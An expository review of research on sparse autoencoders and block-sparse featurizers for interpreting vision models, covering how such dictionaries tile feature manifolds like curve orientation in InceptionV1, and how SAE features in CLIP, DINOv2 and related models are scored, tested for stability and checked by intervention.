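A curve can face any direction, and turning it by one degree barely changes how it looks. An SAE feature's activation measures how strongly something is present, so a single feature can't also represent the curve's orientation. To cover every orientation, an SAE needs several features, each for a range of angles, and a larger dictionary can divide the orientations into narrower ranges. The additional curve features in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* may therefore reflect the design of the SAE as much as the structure of the network.

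Three papers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, develop this objection. Gorton, who also worked on the earlier results, co-wrote one, and Nick Cammarata, who had studied the curve neurons at Distill, co-wrote another. The papers use "feature manifold" for a feature that varies continuously along a curve or surface, as orientation does around a circle, and "tiling" for when an SAE covers a manifold with many narrow features.

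### Why a sparse autoencoder tiles a circle

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of radius one. Four directions (right, left, up and down) are enough to reconstruct every point, but SAEs with 8 or 24 directions reached a slightly lower loss because each direction covered a shorter arc. The loss kept falling until the dictionary had dozens of directions.

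This happens because the penalty depends on the total strength of the active directions. A point on the circle halfway between two neighboring directions needs both. If they are 90 degrees apart, reconstructing the point exactly takes a strength of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total. With directions every 45 degrees, the total for the worst-placed point is 1.08, and with directions every 15 degrees it is 1.01. Adding directions keeps lowering the penalty, by less each time, even though four are already enough to reconstruct every point on the circle exactly.

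This matters because a dictionary has a limited number of directions. Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as allocating those directions among features. If feature *i* occurs with probability pᵢ and the SAE gives it nᵢ directions, the feature adds pᵢL(nᵢ) to the average loss, where L(nᵢ) is the loss when the feature is present. An ordinary on-off feature needs one direction, and a second doesn't lower the loss, so if all features were like that, an SAE with N directions would learn the N most common ones. For a manifold, each additional direction lowers the loss further. If the manifold is common enough, its thousandth direction can lower the average loss more than the first direction for a rare feature.

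How many more features a larger dictionary finds depends on two rates. Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature falls as n^−β when *n* directions represent it. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size N, but if β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about 5.4 times as many features, and the share of directions that represent new features keeps shrinking as the dictionary grows.

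A single manifold can be enough to cause this. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature a manifold and left all the others on-off. With β far below α, a simulated SAE with 100 million directions found only 3 million features, because nearly all the other directions went to the manifold. This is a problem for the coverage gap because a huge dictionary could miss rare features, and its size would be a poor guide to how many features the network has.

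The paper also contains a good argument against the concern it raises. Every point on the circle in the experiment had the same strength, whereas real features can vary in strength. When the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling. The loss levelled off at about two directions per dimension, one for each sign, or four for a circle.

The encoder is probably the reason, because it can pick out a narrow range of angles only if the input's strength is constant. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed threshold, so a direction tuned to fire within 15 degrees of its target at strength 1 would fire within about 61 degrees at strength 2 and not at all at strength 0.5.

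Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength the more realistic case, but they leave open whether real SAEs waste capacity in this way, since nobody knows α or β for a real network. They guess that α is between 0.07 and 0.34, based on the rate at which language models improve with size. Spheres of six to eight dimensions, with all points at the same strength, gave a β of roughly 0.05. SAEs would waste capacity at those values, but the α range rests on what they call a highly speculative argument, and the β value no longer holds once strength varies.

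In an SAE with 7,680 features trained on InceptionV1's mixed3b layer, a meaningful fraction of the features pointed in almost the same direction as another feature, as expected if the SAE tiles a continuous feature. Duplicate features would produce the same pattern, though, and the L1 penalty does little to prevent them, because two copies at half strength incur the same penalty as one at full strength.

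### Features made of several directions

One way to keep a dictionary from breaking up a circle is to let each feature span several directions instead of one. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduces block-sparse featurizers, which divide the dictionary into blocks of directions that switch on together. The encoder computes a coordinate for every direction in every block. It then computes each block's norm, which is the length of its coordinate vector, keeps the *k* blocks with the largest norms and sets the others to zero. The decoder sums the directions in the remaining blocks, each multiplied by its coordinate.

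A block of two directions can represent orientation. A curve facing right might produce the coordinates (1, 0), a curve facing up (0, 1), one halfway between them (0.71, 0.71), and one facing left (−1, 0). The norm is 1 for all four, so the block is equally active each time, and the coordinates give the orientation. The method has no ReLU, because a ReLU would remove negative coordinates and limit this block to a quarter of the circle. The axes within a block are arbitrary, since any rotated pair describes the same plane. Fel and colleagues therefore interpret a block using principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which its output varies most.

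The method has three versions. The first learns the encoder and decoder without constraints. The second, called "Grassmannian", keeps the directions within a block perpendicular and reuses them as the encoder. It produced most of the results below. The third, called group lasso, shrinks the block norms towards zero instead of fixing the number of active blocks.

Comparing these with an SAE on reconstruction alone would be unfair, because reconstruction always improves as blocks get larger. Fel and colleagues instead count the bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. The total covers the list of active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error, and a share of the bits needed to transmit the dictionary. Naming *k* active blocks out of G takes log₂ C(G, k) bits, where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose them. For 10 blocks out of 1,000, that is about 78 bits. If each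 block has three directions, an SAE with the same 3,000 directions and 30 of them active needs about 239 bits to name them. Both methods then transmit 30 coordinates.

The gap is real only if the three directions in a block belong together and the SAE needs three features where the other method needs one block. An SAE that tiles might need only one narrow feature per concept, and naming 10 features out of 3,000 takes only about 94 bits. Its reconstruction would be worse, but the total bit count includes that error, so comparing totals is fairer than comparing only the bits used to name features.

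Before turning to real networks, Fel and colleagues tested the method on artificial activations whose contents they knew. They placed 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were single directions and half were curved or flat shapes such as circles, spheres and doughnuts. Each activation was the sum of four features. For each feature, they took the block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the feature's variance that block reconstructed. The three versions of the method scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 that a solver reached when given the true subspaces. An ordinary TopK SAE scored about 0.53. SMixAE, a rival method that also groups directions, improved from 0.71 to 0.85 when they let its coordinates go negative and selected its groups by norm.

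These activations follow exactly the assumption behind block-sparse featurizers, so the test shows that the method works when the assumption is true. The SAE's low score of 0.53 measures how badly it scatters a shape across its features, not how much of the shape it loses. Fel and colleagues credited it with only as many features as the shape has dimensions, which is two for a circle. An SAE that divided the circle among twelve features would get credit for only two, even if all twelve together rebuilt it perfectly.

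### One block for every curve

Fel and colleagues then trained a Grassmannian featurizer on InceptionV1 with 16 directions per block, far more than a circle needs, and repeated the experiment with drawn curves. One block stayed active for every orientation, whereas each neuron or SAE feature covers only a narrow range.

As a drawn curve rotates through 360 degrees, the output of this block traces a closed loop in its 16-dimensional space. Fourier analysis splits the loop into modes that complete one, two, three or more cycles per rotation of the curve. The first three modes account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance, and faster modes account for the remaining 11%.

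The hand of the second mode goes round twice, so it points the same way for a curve at 30 degrees and for the same curve upside down, at 210 degrees. A neuron that depended on this mode alone would respond equally to both. Fel and colleagues use this to explain why some families of curve-related neurons described in the Circuits series repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360. The explanation fits, but it would fit almost any response that repeats every 180 degrees, because such responses consist entirely of even-numbered modes, of which the second is the slowest.

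The higher modes also connect the block to the narrow detectors found earlier. With only the first mode, cos θ, the response falls to half its peak when the curve is 60 degrees from the preferred orientation. Adding cos 2θ and cos 3θ reduces that angle to about 28 degrees. One block with several modes can therefore contain a family of sharply tuned curve neurons.

However, a family of separate, sharply tuned neurons will always produce higher modes as a curve rotates in front of it. This is the main reason to be careful with the claim that the block reveals a new structure.

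Fel and colleagues included a check in an appendix. They kept the first mode of the network's response, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total strength, and passed the result through the same block. Each higher mode then held about 0.04% of the variance, compared with 18.3% and 12.0% for the second and third modes in the real data. That rules out random noise. But the noise was independent at each of 1,800 orientations, a fifth of a degree apart, and a network whose response changes smoothly as a curve turns would never vary independently between orientations that close.

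A set of separate detectors is a tougher comparison. If each had a bell-shaped response to orientation with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, together they would put about 43%, 30%, 16% and 7% of their variance in the first four modes. The shares for InceptionV1's raw response, before it passes through the block, are 43.6%, 25.9%, 16.8% and 7.4%. The width of 20 degrees is chosen to fit, but that one number reproduces all four shares fairly well. The modes are real, but the narrow curve neurons described in 2020 would produce roughly the same ones, so the modes can't show whether the network treats orientation as one continuous quantity or as a row of separate detectors.

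The block's size raises a similar problem, because sixteen dimensions leave room for a separate axis for each of the ten curve neurons in mixed3b. A single block could therefore cover all orientations without merging anything. Training also encourages the grouping. A curve between two preferred orientations excites both neighbouring detectors, and putting them in the same block uses only one of the *k* blocks that may be active. Fel and colleagues call the many curve features of an SAE an artifact of the method rather than a property of the network. By the same reasoning, the single block could be an artifact of their own method.

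It is also unclear how the block responds to photographs, because Fel and colleagues measured the curve modes only on drawn curves. Each drawing contains one clean curve, and all orientations appear equally often in the experiment. The Distill team's results were much less tidy on photographs than on drawings, and a block with 16 dimensions has more room than a neuron to respond to other things.

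An intervention that rotates the activation inside the block but leaves the image unchanged would be more informative. If the circle and spiral detectors in the next layer responded smoothly at every angle as if the curve had turned, including at angles between the neurons' preferred orientations, the case for one continuous feature would be much stronger. The paper reports no such experiment on InceptionV1. Even a positive result would leave the individual neurons as a real part of the computation, because the network applies its ReLU to each one separately.

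### Recovering a manifold from an ordinary SAE

If an SAE spreads a circle across its features without losing it, one might be able to reconstruct the circle from those features afterwards. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) worked out how this could be done in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, using artificial data and the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

An SAE can capture, shatter or dilute a manifold. In capture, a few features span the whole manifold and are active at every point on it, like the axes of a graph. In shattering, each feature is active only in its own small region. In dilution, many features cover overlapping regions, and no small set of them accounts for the whole manifold. On artificial data with four shapes present at a time, capture was best when the SAE also had about four active features. With more active features, the result moved towards dilution.

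In Llama, five kinds of SAE all showed dilution, meaning that they needed many more features to reconstruct a manifold than the manifold has dimensions. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where one feature fires for cold weather and another for extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but neither feature shows that the model arranges temperatures along a line.

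To find the groups, Bhalla and colleagues recorded only whether each feature was on or off and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. It assigns each pattern of activity a probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where sᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is on and −1 if it is off. The number hᵢ accounts for how often the feature fires overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features fire together more than the rest of the dictionary would predict, and negative if they avoid each other. Both are signs that two features belong to the same manifold. Features that jointly span it fire together, while features that tile it take turns. An algorithm then gathers features with strong links of either sign into groups.

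Features of the same manifold often did not point in similar directions. When Bhalla and colleagues compared ways to measure how related features are, similarity of direction failed to separate the manifolds for colours, days and temperature, while the Ising links separated them well. An SAE could therefore tile a manifold without having the near-duplicate directions that Michaud and colleagues had looked for as a sign of tiling.

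The grouping recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias in Llama, as well as one that nobody had been looking for, which tracks the uncertainty of scientific measurements. Individual features matched poorly between different SAEs, but on inputs from a single manifold, each SAE's features together described nearly the same shape. Still, Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable", because features that respond to several things blur the pattern of which features fire together.

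Neither they nor Fel and colleagues tried the grouping on InceptionV1, so it is unknown whether its SAE curve features would yield the same circle and modes as the block. The grouping seems likely to work better there than in Llama. Each position in an image usually contains at most one curve, so features for distant orientations should rarely be active together, and Gorton's group crosscoder had already grouped the curve features into one family by a different method. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun accept that SAEs fragment manifolds more than they lose them. They see blocks as better because the grouping happens during training, which avoids a second round of analysis and the computation it requires.

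### Blocks in larger vision models

Curves were a test case with a known answer, but Fel and colleagues also applied the method to the last layer of DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, where nobody knew in advance what features to expect. This partly closes the transfer gap, since the same method ran on a convolutional network and on a transformer.

Fel and colleagues first asked how many dimensions a typical feature has. They mainly used the stable rank, which is the total variance of a block divided by its variance along the most variable direction. It is 1 if the block behaves like an SAE feature. The average stable rank levelled off near 3, even when blocks had 16 dimensions available. They conclude that most concepts in DINOv3 have two to four dimensions.

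That figure depends a good deal on the measure. The stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions, so the curve block in InceptionV1 would score about 3.4 if each mode divides its variance evenly between its two dimensions, even though the three largest modes take up six. An appendix to the paper also reports the effective rank, which gives weaker directions more weight. For two of the three versions, it was about ten of the 16 available dimensions (roughly 60 to 66%). It seems safe to say that most blocks have more than one dimension, but much less safe to say that they have three.

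The description-length results support the same conclusion, also with qualifications. Fel and colleagues allowed an error of 20% of the variance because that much error in the activations barely affected DINOv3's performance on classification and segmentation. Depth estimation required an error of 10% or less. At 20% error, Grassmannian blocks of two to four dimensions gave shorter descriptions than an SAE for every dictionary width and number of active blocks tested.

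In these comparisons, a code with three-dimensional blocks has three times as many directions and active coordinates as the SAE beside it. The count includes these extra directions and coordinates, so the comparison is less unfair than it sounds. But for the version with a free encoder, the best block size was sometimes 1, which is just an SAE. The differences near the optimum were small, and Fel and colleagues trust the general direction of the effect more than any particular block size.

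Single blocks also detected ImageNet classes better than single SAE features did. This comparison favored blocks, because Fel and colleagues used the class labels to fit the most useful direction within each block, while an SAE feature has only one direction. Maps of where blocks fire across an image were also smoother, by a factor of about five for four-dimensional blocks at one setting, which suggests that blocks follow connected regions rather than scattered patches.

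The most concrete finding is that two blocks respond to lighting regardless of the object. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun around and above them, and searched for blocks whose output changed with the sun's position across all twelve. One block followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and another followed the amount of shadow. Because the renderer records the true lighting, they could compare it with the norm of the sunlight block, which followed the correct curve at every height of the sun.

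As with the drawn curves, the experimenters controlled the cause, in this case the lighting. But they picked the two blocks because those blocks matched the lighting on these models, so some of the agreement comes from the selection. The norm is also a single number, and an SAE feature's strength could in principle follow brightness just as well. Fel and colleagues expect an SAE to split lighting into many features, one for each region and intensity, but they did not run the same search on an SAE.

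Fel and colleagues intervened only on a third model, the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. They asked it for a picture of a pretzel and, during generation, fixed the pretzel block at different points taken from real activations. The model produced pretzels with different twists and knots. Moving step by step across similar blocks for hats and cups of coffee mostly produced gradual changes in the hat's brim or the pattern in the milk. The contents of a block therefore affect what this model draws. However, they judged the results by eye and did not measure how much better a block works than a handful of related SAE features adjusted together.

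## Testing the features found in CLIP and other vision transformers

Vision transformers have no equivalent of the Distill catalogue to check features against. An SAE trained on CLIP or DINOv2 produces thousands of features, and researchers have to decide which ones to trust.

A believable feature should respond to one thing and reappear in a second training run. Changing the feature should also change the model's output in the way its label predicts. Researchers have tested each property, but none of the main studies tested all three on the same features.

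### Scoring how alike a feature's images are

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a "monosemanticity score" for single neurons and features. Like the earlier measure by Klindt and colleagues, the score is higher when the images that activate a feature resemble each other. The earlier measure used only the top five images, while this one uses every image in a large set and gives more weight to those with stronger activations.

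A separate vision model, usually DINOv2, first turns each image into a vector. The cosine similarity sₙₘ between two vectors measures how alike images *n* and *m* are. Pach and colleagues then rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest in the set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The weight rₙₘ of a pair is the product of its two rescaled activations, and the score is the weighted average similarity over all pairs of different images:

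score = Σ rₙₘsₙₘ / Σ rₙₘ

(The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. That would give almost zero for any feature that rarely fires, so the reported scores presumably come from the weighted average that the text describes.)

Suppose a feature has rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8 for two photographs of koalas and 0.1 for a photograph of a bus. The koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the bus photograph. The koala pair gets a weight of 0.8, while the other two pairs get 0.1 and 0.08. The score is about 0.75, compared with a plain average similarity of 0.37.

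Pach and colleagues applied the score to a large CLIP model at five points, from the middle of the network to its final output. Neurons averaged 0.0135 at all five, and SAE features averaged between 0.03 and 0.23, depending on the layer and the SAE. The paper's main table gives the best score in each dictionary, which is 0.01 for neurons and up to 1.00 for SAE features. Using the best score favors wide dictionaries, because the best of 65,000 features will usually beat the best of 1,000. A perfect score is also a little suspicious, because it requires all the images that activate a feature to have the same vector. That could happen if the feature fires only for two copies of one photograph.

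The low scores for neurons barely vary from one neuron to the next, which suggests that they reflect something other than what each neuron detects. A coordinate of the residual stream can be positive or negative, so after rescaling, most images probably have a middling activation and most pairs count about equally. The score is then close to the average similarity of all the images in the set. When Pach and colleagues measured similarity with a CLIP model instead of DINOv2, neurons averaged 0.48. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same number, 0.485, as the baseline for ImageNet as a whole.

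A neuron could therefore score about 0.01 even if the 16 images that activated it most strongly all showed parrots, provided it responded moderately to everything else. Outperforming the individual coordinates of a residual stream is an easy test for an SAE anyway.

Sparsity greatly raised the score. Even an SAE with no more features than the layer has neurons averaged 0.12 at CLIP's final output. In a comparison of nested SAEs (explained below), the average rose from 0.07 with 50 active features allowed per image to 0.37 with only one. But the SAE with one active feature captured just 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 75% for the SAE with 50. An SAE that can use only one feature per image does little more than sort images into groups, so it will do well on a score based on similarity.

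As the dictionary grew wider, the average score for an ordinary SAE at the final output rose to 0.19 with four times as many features as the layer had neurons, then fell to 0.13 with 64 times as many. The number of high-scoring features kept growing, but the number of low-scoring ones grew faster. A very wide dictionary may suit a researcher who wants a few clear features to steer with, but it's less helpful for explaining a whole layer.

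### Checking the scores against people

To see whether the score matches human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people two grids of photographs and asked which looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Each grid held the 16 images that most activate one neuron or feature. They collected answers to 1,000 such questions from 71 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and took the majority of three answers to each.

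People chose the grid with the higher score 79% of the time. They did so in over 90% of cases when the scores differed by more than 0.5, in 66% when the difference was between 0.1 and 0.2, and in only 56% when it was below 0.1, where guessing would give 50%. The score can therefore separate a very clear feature from a muddled one. But the average scores of SAEs of different widths mostly differ by less than 0.1, a difference people can barely see between two features.

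The question also tests only whether images look alike, not whether a person understands the feature well enough to predict its response to a new image. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, had earlier used psychophysics, which studies perception through controlled experiments on people, to compare newer vision models with InceptionV1. They found that larger scale alone had not made the models easier to interpret. Since then, Pach and colleagues have collected human judgements of SAE features in CLIP and in SigLIP, a similar model, and another group has collected human ratings across all the layers of a vision transformer. Pach and colleagues did not include InceptionV1, so their study does not show whether people find SAE features in CLIP clearer than InceptionV1's neurons.

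Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features with existing human labels of images, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. They treat each feature as either on or off and look for a small group of features such that at least one is on when the label applies and all are off when it doesn't. A group is useful because an SAE may split a concept. If one feature fires for striped bellies on sparrows and another for striped bellies on woodpeckers, only the two together cover the concept.

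A feature can match a label without detecting what the label describes. For example, a feature matched to striped birds may respond to the background they often sit in front of. Klotz and colleagues therefore created pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as the same bird with a plain belly and with a striped one. Features matched to stripes should switch on in the second image, and those matched to plain bellies should switch off. On CLIP and DINOv2, larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but their features tended to respond less reliably to the edited images. A larger dictionary offers more candidates for every label, so more of the matches may be accidental. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

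### Random controls

The same study ran its measures on SAEs with random weights. Only two measures, the match with human labels and the response to edited images, reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried a less drastic version of this control. They trained SAEs but kept some of the weights random. In one version the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another they could move only slightly. If good scores require an SAE to find the directions a model uses, these SAEs should do badly. On language models, they scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. When used to edit one fact without disturbing others, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. On CLIP, too, the difference between random and trained SAEs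 was not always clear.

All these controls randomise the SAE and leave the vision model unchanged, so they can't show how much of a feature's clarity comes from training the vision model. Klindt and colleagues checked this with an untrained convolutional network. For language models, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reported that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights get similar interpretability scores to SAEs trained on transformers with trained weights.

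We know of no comparable control on an untrained vision transformer. The closest studies, such as *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026), track features as a model trains. The missing control is a weakness in the evidence so far, especially because researchers could easily obtain an untrained model and score its features with the same code.

### Suppressing a feature and watching the output

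A feature that activates on consistent images might still have no effect on the model's output. To test this, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) changed features inside CLIP and DINOv2 and checked how this affected classification or segmentation in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*.

For a given patch, they encode the activation *x* with the SAE, reconstruct it and record the reconstruction error. They then change the strength of one feature, decode again and add the recorded error back. Everything that the SAE failed to capture therefore stays in place, and the whole procedure reduces to moving the activation along one direction:

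x′ = x + (new strength − old strength) × d

where *d* is the feature's direction. Setting a feature of strength 3 to zero subtracts 3*d* and leaves the rest of the activation alone. The later parts of the model then run as usual on *x*′.

The classification experiments use an SAE with 24,576 features, trained on patch activations from the eleventh of CLIP's twelve layers. Stevens and colleagues added a linear classifier for 200 bird species, which was right 79.9% of the time. In one example, the model correctly identifies a blue jay. The user selects the bird's wing, and the SAE's strongest feature there also fires for blue feathers in other photographs. Suppressing it changes the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a "yellow feathers" feature changes another prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and suppressing a feature for black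 necklace markings changes a third from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler.

These are good predictions because they could have failed in several ways. If the answer had stayed "blue jay", the model might not have needed the feature, or other features might have compensated. If the answer had changed to a duck, the intervention would have changed much more than the colour. The label would also be doubtful if suppressing "blue feathers" changed the answer for a brown bird, or if moving the activation equally far in a random direction had also produced the answer "nutcracker".

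Segmentation gives a more detailed test because the model assigns a class to each part of the image, which shows where a change occurs. Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "sand" feature in DINOv2 at every patch of a beach photograph. The model then labeled the sandy areas "earth, ground" and "water", and its labels for the rest of the picture barely changed. In a street scene, suppressing a feature for cars also removed a van from the segmentation, so "car" was probably too narrow a description of the feature. When they suppressed a "bed" feature, the model sensibly relabeled the pillows as "pillow", but it relabeled the bedspread as "table", which makes less sense.

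The individual examples are persuasive, but Stevens and colleagues chose features through an interactive display and did not report how often a prediction failed across a random sample of features and images, or the effect of random directions. They also intervened near the output, with only one transformer layer and a linear classifier left to run. At that point, a feature can change the answer simply because its direction overlaps with the one the classifier uses for that class. This shows that the feature matters to the answer, but doesn't explain how the earlier layers arrived at it.

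Pach and colleagues tested steering in LLaVA, which passes CLIP's output to a language model to answer questions about images. They set one SAE feature to 100 at every patch, asked LLaVA to describe the picture in one word, and measured that word's similarity to the 16 images that most activate the feature. Across 1,000 features, with a blank white picture as input, steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names score 0.185 and correct pairs score 0.283, so steering moved the average from about 28% to 76% of the way from the random score to the correct one.

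This is much stronger evidence than a few chosen pictures. It shows that a feature can push the model towards a concept, but it doesn't show that the model relies on that feature when processing an ordinary photograph. Pach and colleagues also suppressed concepts such as knives and laptops by giving features negative values, which don't occur in normal use. Other researchers have suppressed features to make CLIP less susceptible to misleading text in images.

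Stevens and colleagues also used their dictionaries to compare models. One CLIP feature activates on pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement at Copacabana, but not on pictures of Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The nearest DINOv2 feature activates on some of the Brazilian pictures, but its strongest activations in ImageNet are on photographs of lamps. The researchers conclude that CLIP learned about countries from training with captions in a way that DINOv2 did not from training on images alone.

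That is plausible, but a concept missing from an SAE may still be present in the model. Another dictionary might have contained a Brazil feature. Universal SAEs might allow a fairer comparison because they use one dictionary to find concepts shared by several vision encoders. A comparison that uses separate dictionaries depends heavily on whether an SAE finds the same features each time it is trained.

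### Training the same dictionary twice

Training an SAE again on the same activations often doesn't produce the same dictionary. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs four times on the same activations, changing only the random seed. They compared two dictionaries by pairing their directions one-to-one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. This average is 1 for identical dictionaries and near 0 for dictionaries with nothing in common.

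For DINOv2, the TopK SAE scored 0.54. The paper suggests this means that roughly half the concepts return in a second run and the other half are new, though the average would be the same if every direction in the dictionary had moved by 57 degrees. An SAE with an L1 penalty scored higher, at 0.71, but reconstructed the activations less accurately. In one example, the second most important feature for recognising rabbits had a similarity of only 0.58 to its match in the next run.

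An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere. Fel and colleagues' archetypal SAE requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. If the data contained only the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), the dictionary could include (0.5, 0.5) but not (1, −1), even if (1, −1) would reduce the error. The name comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method from 1994 that describes data as mixtures of extreme cases.

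DINOv2 produces over 250 million patch activations from ImageNet, too many to average over at each training step. Fel and colleagues therefore used k-means to condense them into 32,000 cluster centres and built the directions from those. They also let each direction move a small distance away from its average. In the formula

D = WC + Λ

the rows of D are the dictionary's directions, C holds the cluster centres, W holds the weights and Λ holds the small corrections. Only W and Λ change during training. With these corrections, stability on DINOv2 rose to 0.93, while the share of variance explained hardly fell, from 89.5% to 89.3%.

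The method has other drawbacks. It needs a clustering step before training, and 2% of its features were dead, while TopK had none. The two most similar directions in its dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for TopK, so some features are near-duplicates.

The directions in the archetypal dictionary are also closer together. The most common direction accounts for about 17% of the total squared length, based on the stable rank of 5.9, compared with about 0.7% in the TopK dictionary. Fel and colleagues regard this as useful structure. It may also raise the stability score, because directions with a large shared component resemble each other whether or not they represent the same concept. This similarity probably can't explain a score of 0.93 by itself. But in the published code, each archetypal dictionary also begins as a list of cluster centres, so two runs that use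 the same centres start with the same dictionary. Starting an ordinary TopK SAE from those centres would show how much of the improvement comes from the restriction.

Repeatable features can still be wrong, so Fel and colleagues also tested whether SAEs could recover known objects. They made collages of four objects drawn from sets of nine to 20, passed them through a vision model, and looked for a single feature that signalled the presence of each object. On DINOv2, TopK reached an accuracy of 81% and the archetypal version 94%. The 81% is less impressive than it seems because, in a set of 20 objects, each object is missing from four out of five collages, so a feature that never fires would be right 80% of the time.

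Korznikov and colleagues made a similar point with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. They trained four kinds of SAE, and each explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK, the best, recovered 43%. Almost all the features the SAEs recovered were common ones. This adds to the doubts Michaud and colleagues raised about whether large dictionaries cover a network's rare features.

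### Nested dictionaries

With an ordinary SAE, the researcher has to choose a single level of detail. A small dictionary might have one feature for dogs, while a large one has features for many breeds and perhaps none for dogs in general. Nested or "Matryoshka" SAEs are designed to learn several levels at once.

Pach and colleagues' nested SAEs reconstruct each activation four times, first using only about the first 6% of the features, then using two successively larger groups that each include the previous one, and finally using the whole dictionary. The training loss adds up the errors of these reconstructions, so the first group has to learn broad features that are useful on their own, and later features can add detail. At most widths and layers, nested SAEs had somewhat higher monosemanticity scores than ordinary ones, but they usually explained slightly less of the variance.

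Pach and colleagues also compared the levels with biological classification. They trained a nested SAE on photographs of animals and plants, with groups sized to match the number of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection. For each feature, they measured how closely related the species in its top images were, with higher scores for closer relatives. The averages for the five levels were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06. Later features are generally more specific, but the levels don't match the biological ranks, and the first average comes from only three features.

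In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained an SAE with nested sets of active features instead of nested dictionaries. The SAE reconstructs each CLIP vector from its strongest feature, then its two strongest, then four, and so on up to the full dictionary. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors in these reconstructions. After training, a user can choose how many features to keep, or keep every feature with a positive activation.

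One version of the nested dictionary, used in full, left less than 1% of the variance unexplained while 83% of its features were zero. A TopK SAE with 64 active features left 17% unexplained. However, the nested dictionary had eight times as many features as the CLIP vector has coordinates, so with 17% of its features active, it used about 1.4 active features per coordinate. Low error should be expected with that many active features. Although only a small share of the dictionary was active, a person would still have to read hundreds of features to understand one image.

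Zaigrajew and colleagues named features by comparing each feature's direction with CLIP's vectors for words, and identified over 120 concepts. Their smallest dictionary has 4,096 features, so they named at most about 3% of the features in any dictionary.

### Building sparsity into CLIP

Prisma, an open-source toolkit for interpreting vision models, comes with SAEs for every layer of CLIP's image model. When Qin and colleagues ran a small CLIP model on the reconstructions from one of these SAEs, the model's average accuracy on six image datasets fell from 57.5% to 56.6%.

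SAEs have also had trouble with CLIP's shared space for images and text. According to Qin and colleagues, Papadimitriou and others trained SAEs on that space in 2025 and found that most features fired only for images or only for text. An earlier method, presented in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024), avoids this problem by using words as the dictionary and writing each CLIP vector as a sparse sum of word vectors. The method needs no training, so its dictionary doesn't vary with the random seed, but it can't discover a concept that is missing from the word list.

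*Sparse CLIP* trains a new CLIP model with sparse output instead of using a separate dictionary. Qin and colleagues widened CLIP's usual output from 768 numbers to 55,296 and put a ReLU after it, so that none of the numbers can be negative.

The model needs no penalty for active features, roughly because CLIP's training pushes an image's vector away from the vectors of other images' captions. In an ordinary CLIP model, two vectors can be perpendicular even if every coordinate is active, because positive and negative products cancel. Without negative numbers, the products can't cancel, so an image and a wrong caption are perpendicular only if they share no active features. The easiest way to do this for many wrong captions is to keep most features at zero. In the two large models that Qin and colleagues trained, on 2.2 billion pairs of images and text, about 365 and 260 features were active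 at a time.

The less sparse of the two averaged 75.6% on the same six sets of images, against 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP model trained for comparison. It did slightly worse on ImageNet itself (77.1% against 78.0%) and clearly worse at matching photographs with captions. Its first choice of caption for a photograph was correct 59.9% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary model. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse model concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things. The wider output makes the image model 14% larger, so they can't say whether sparsity or the extra parameters produced the gains.

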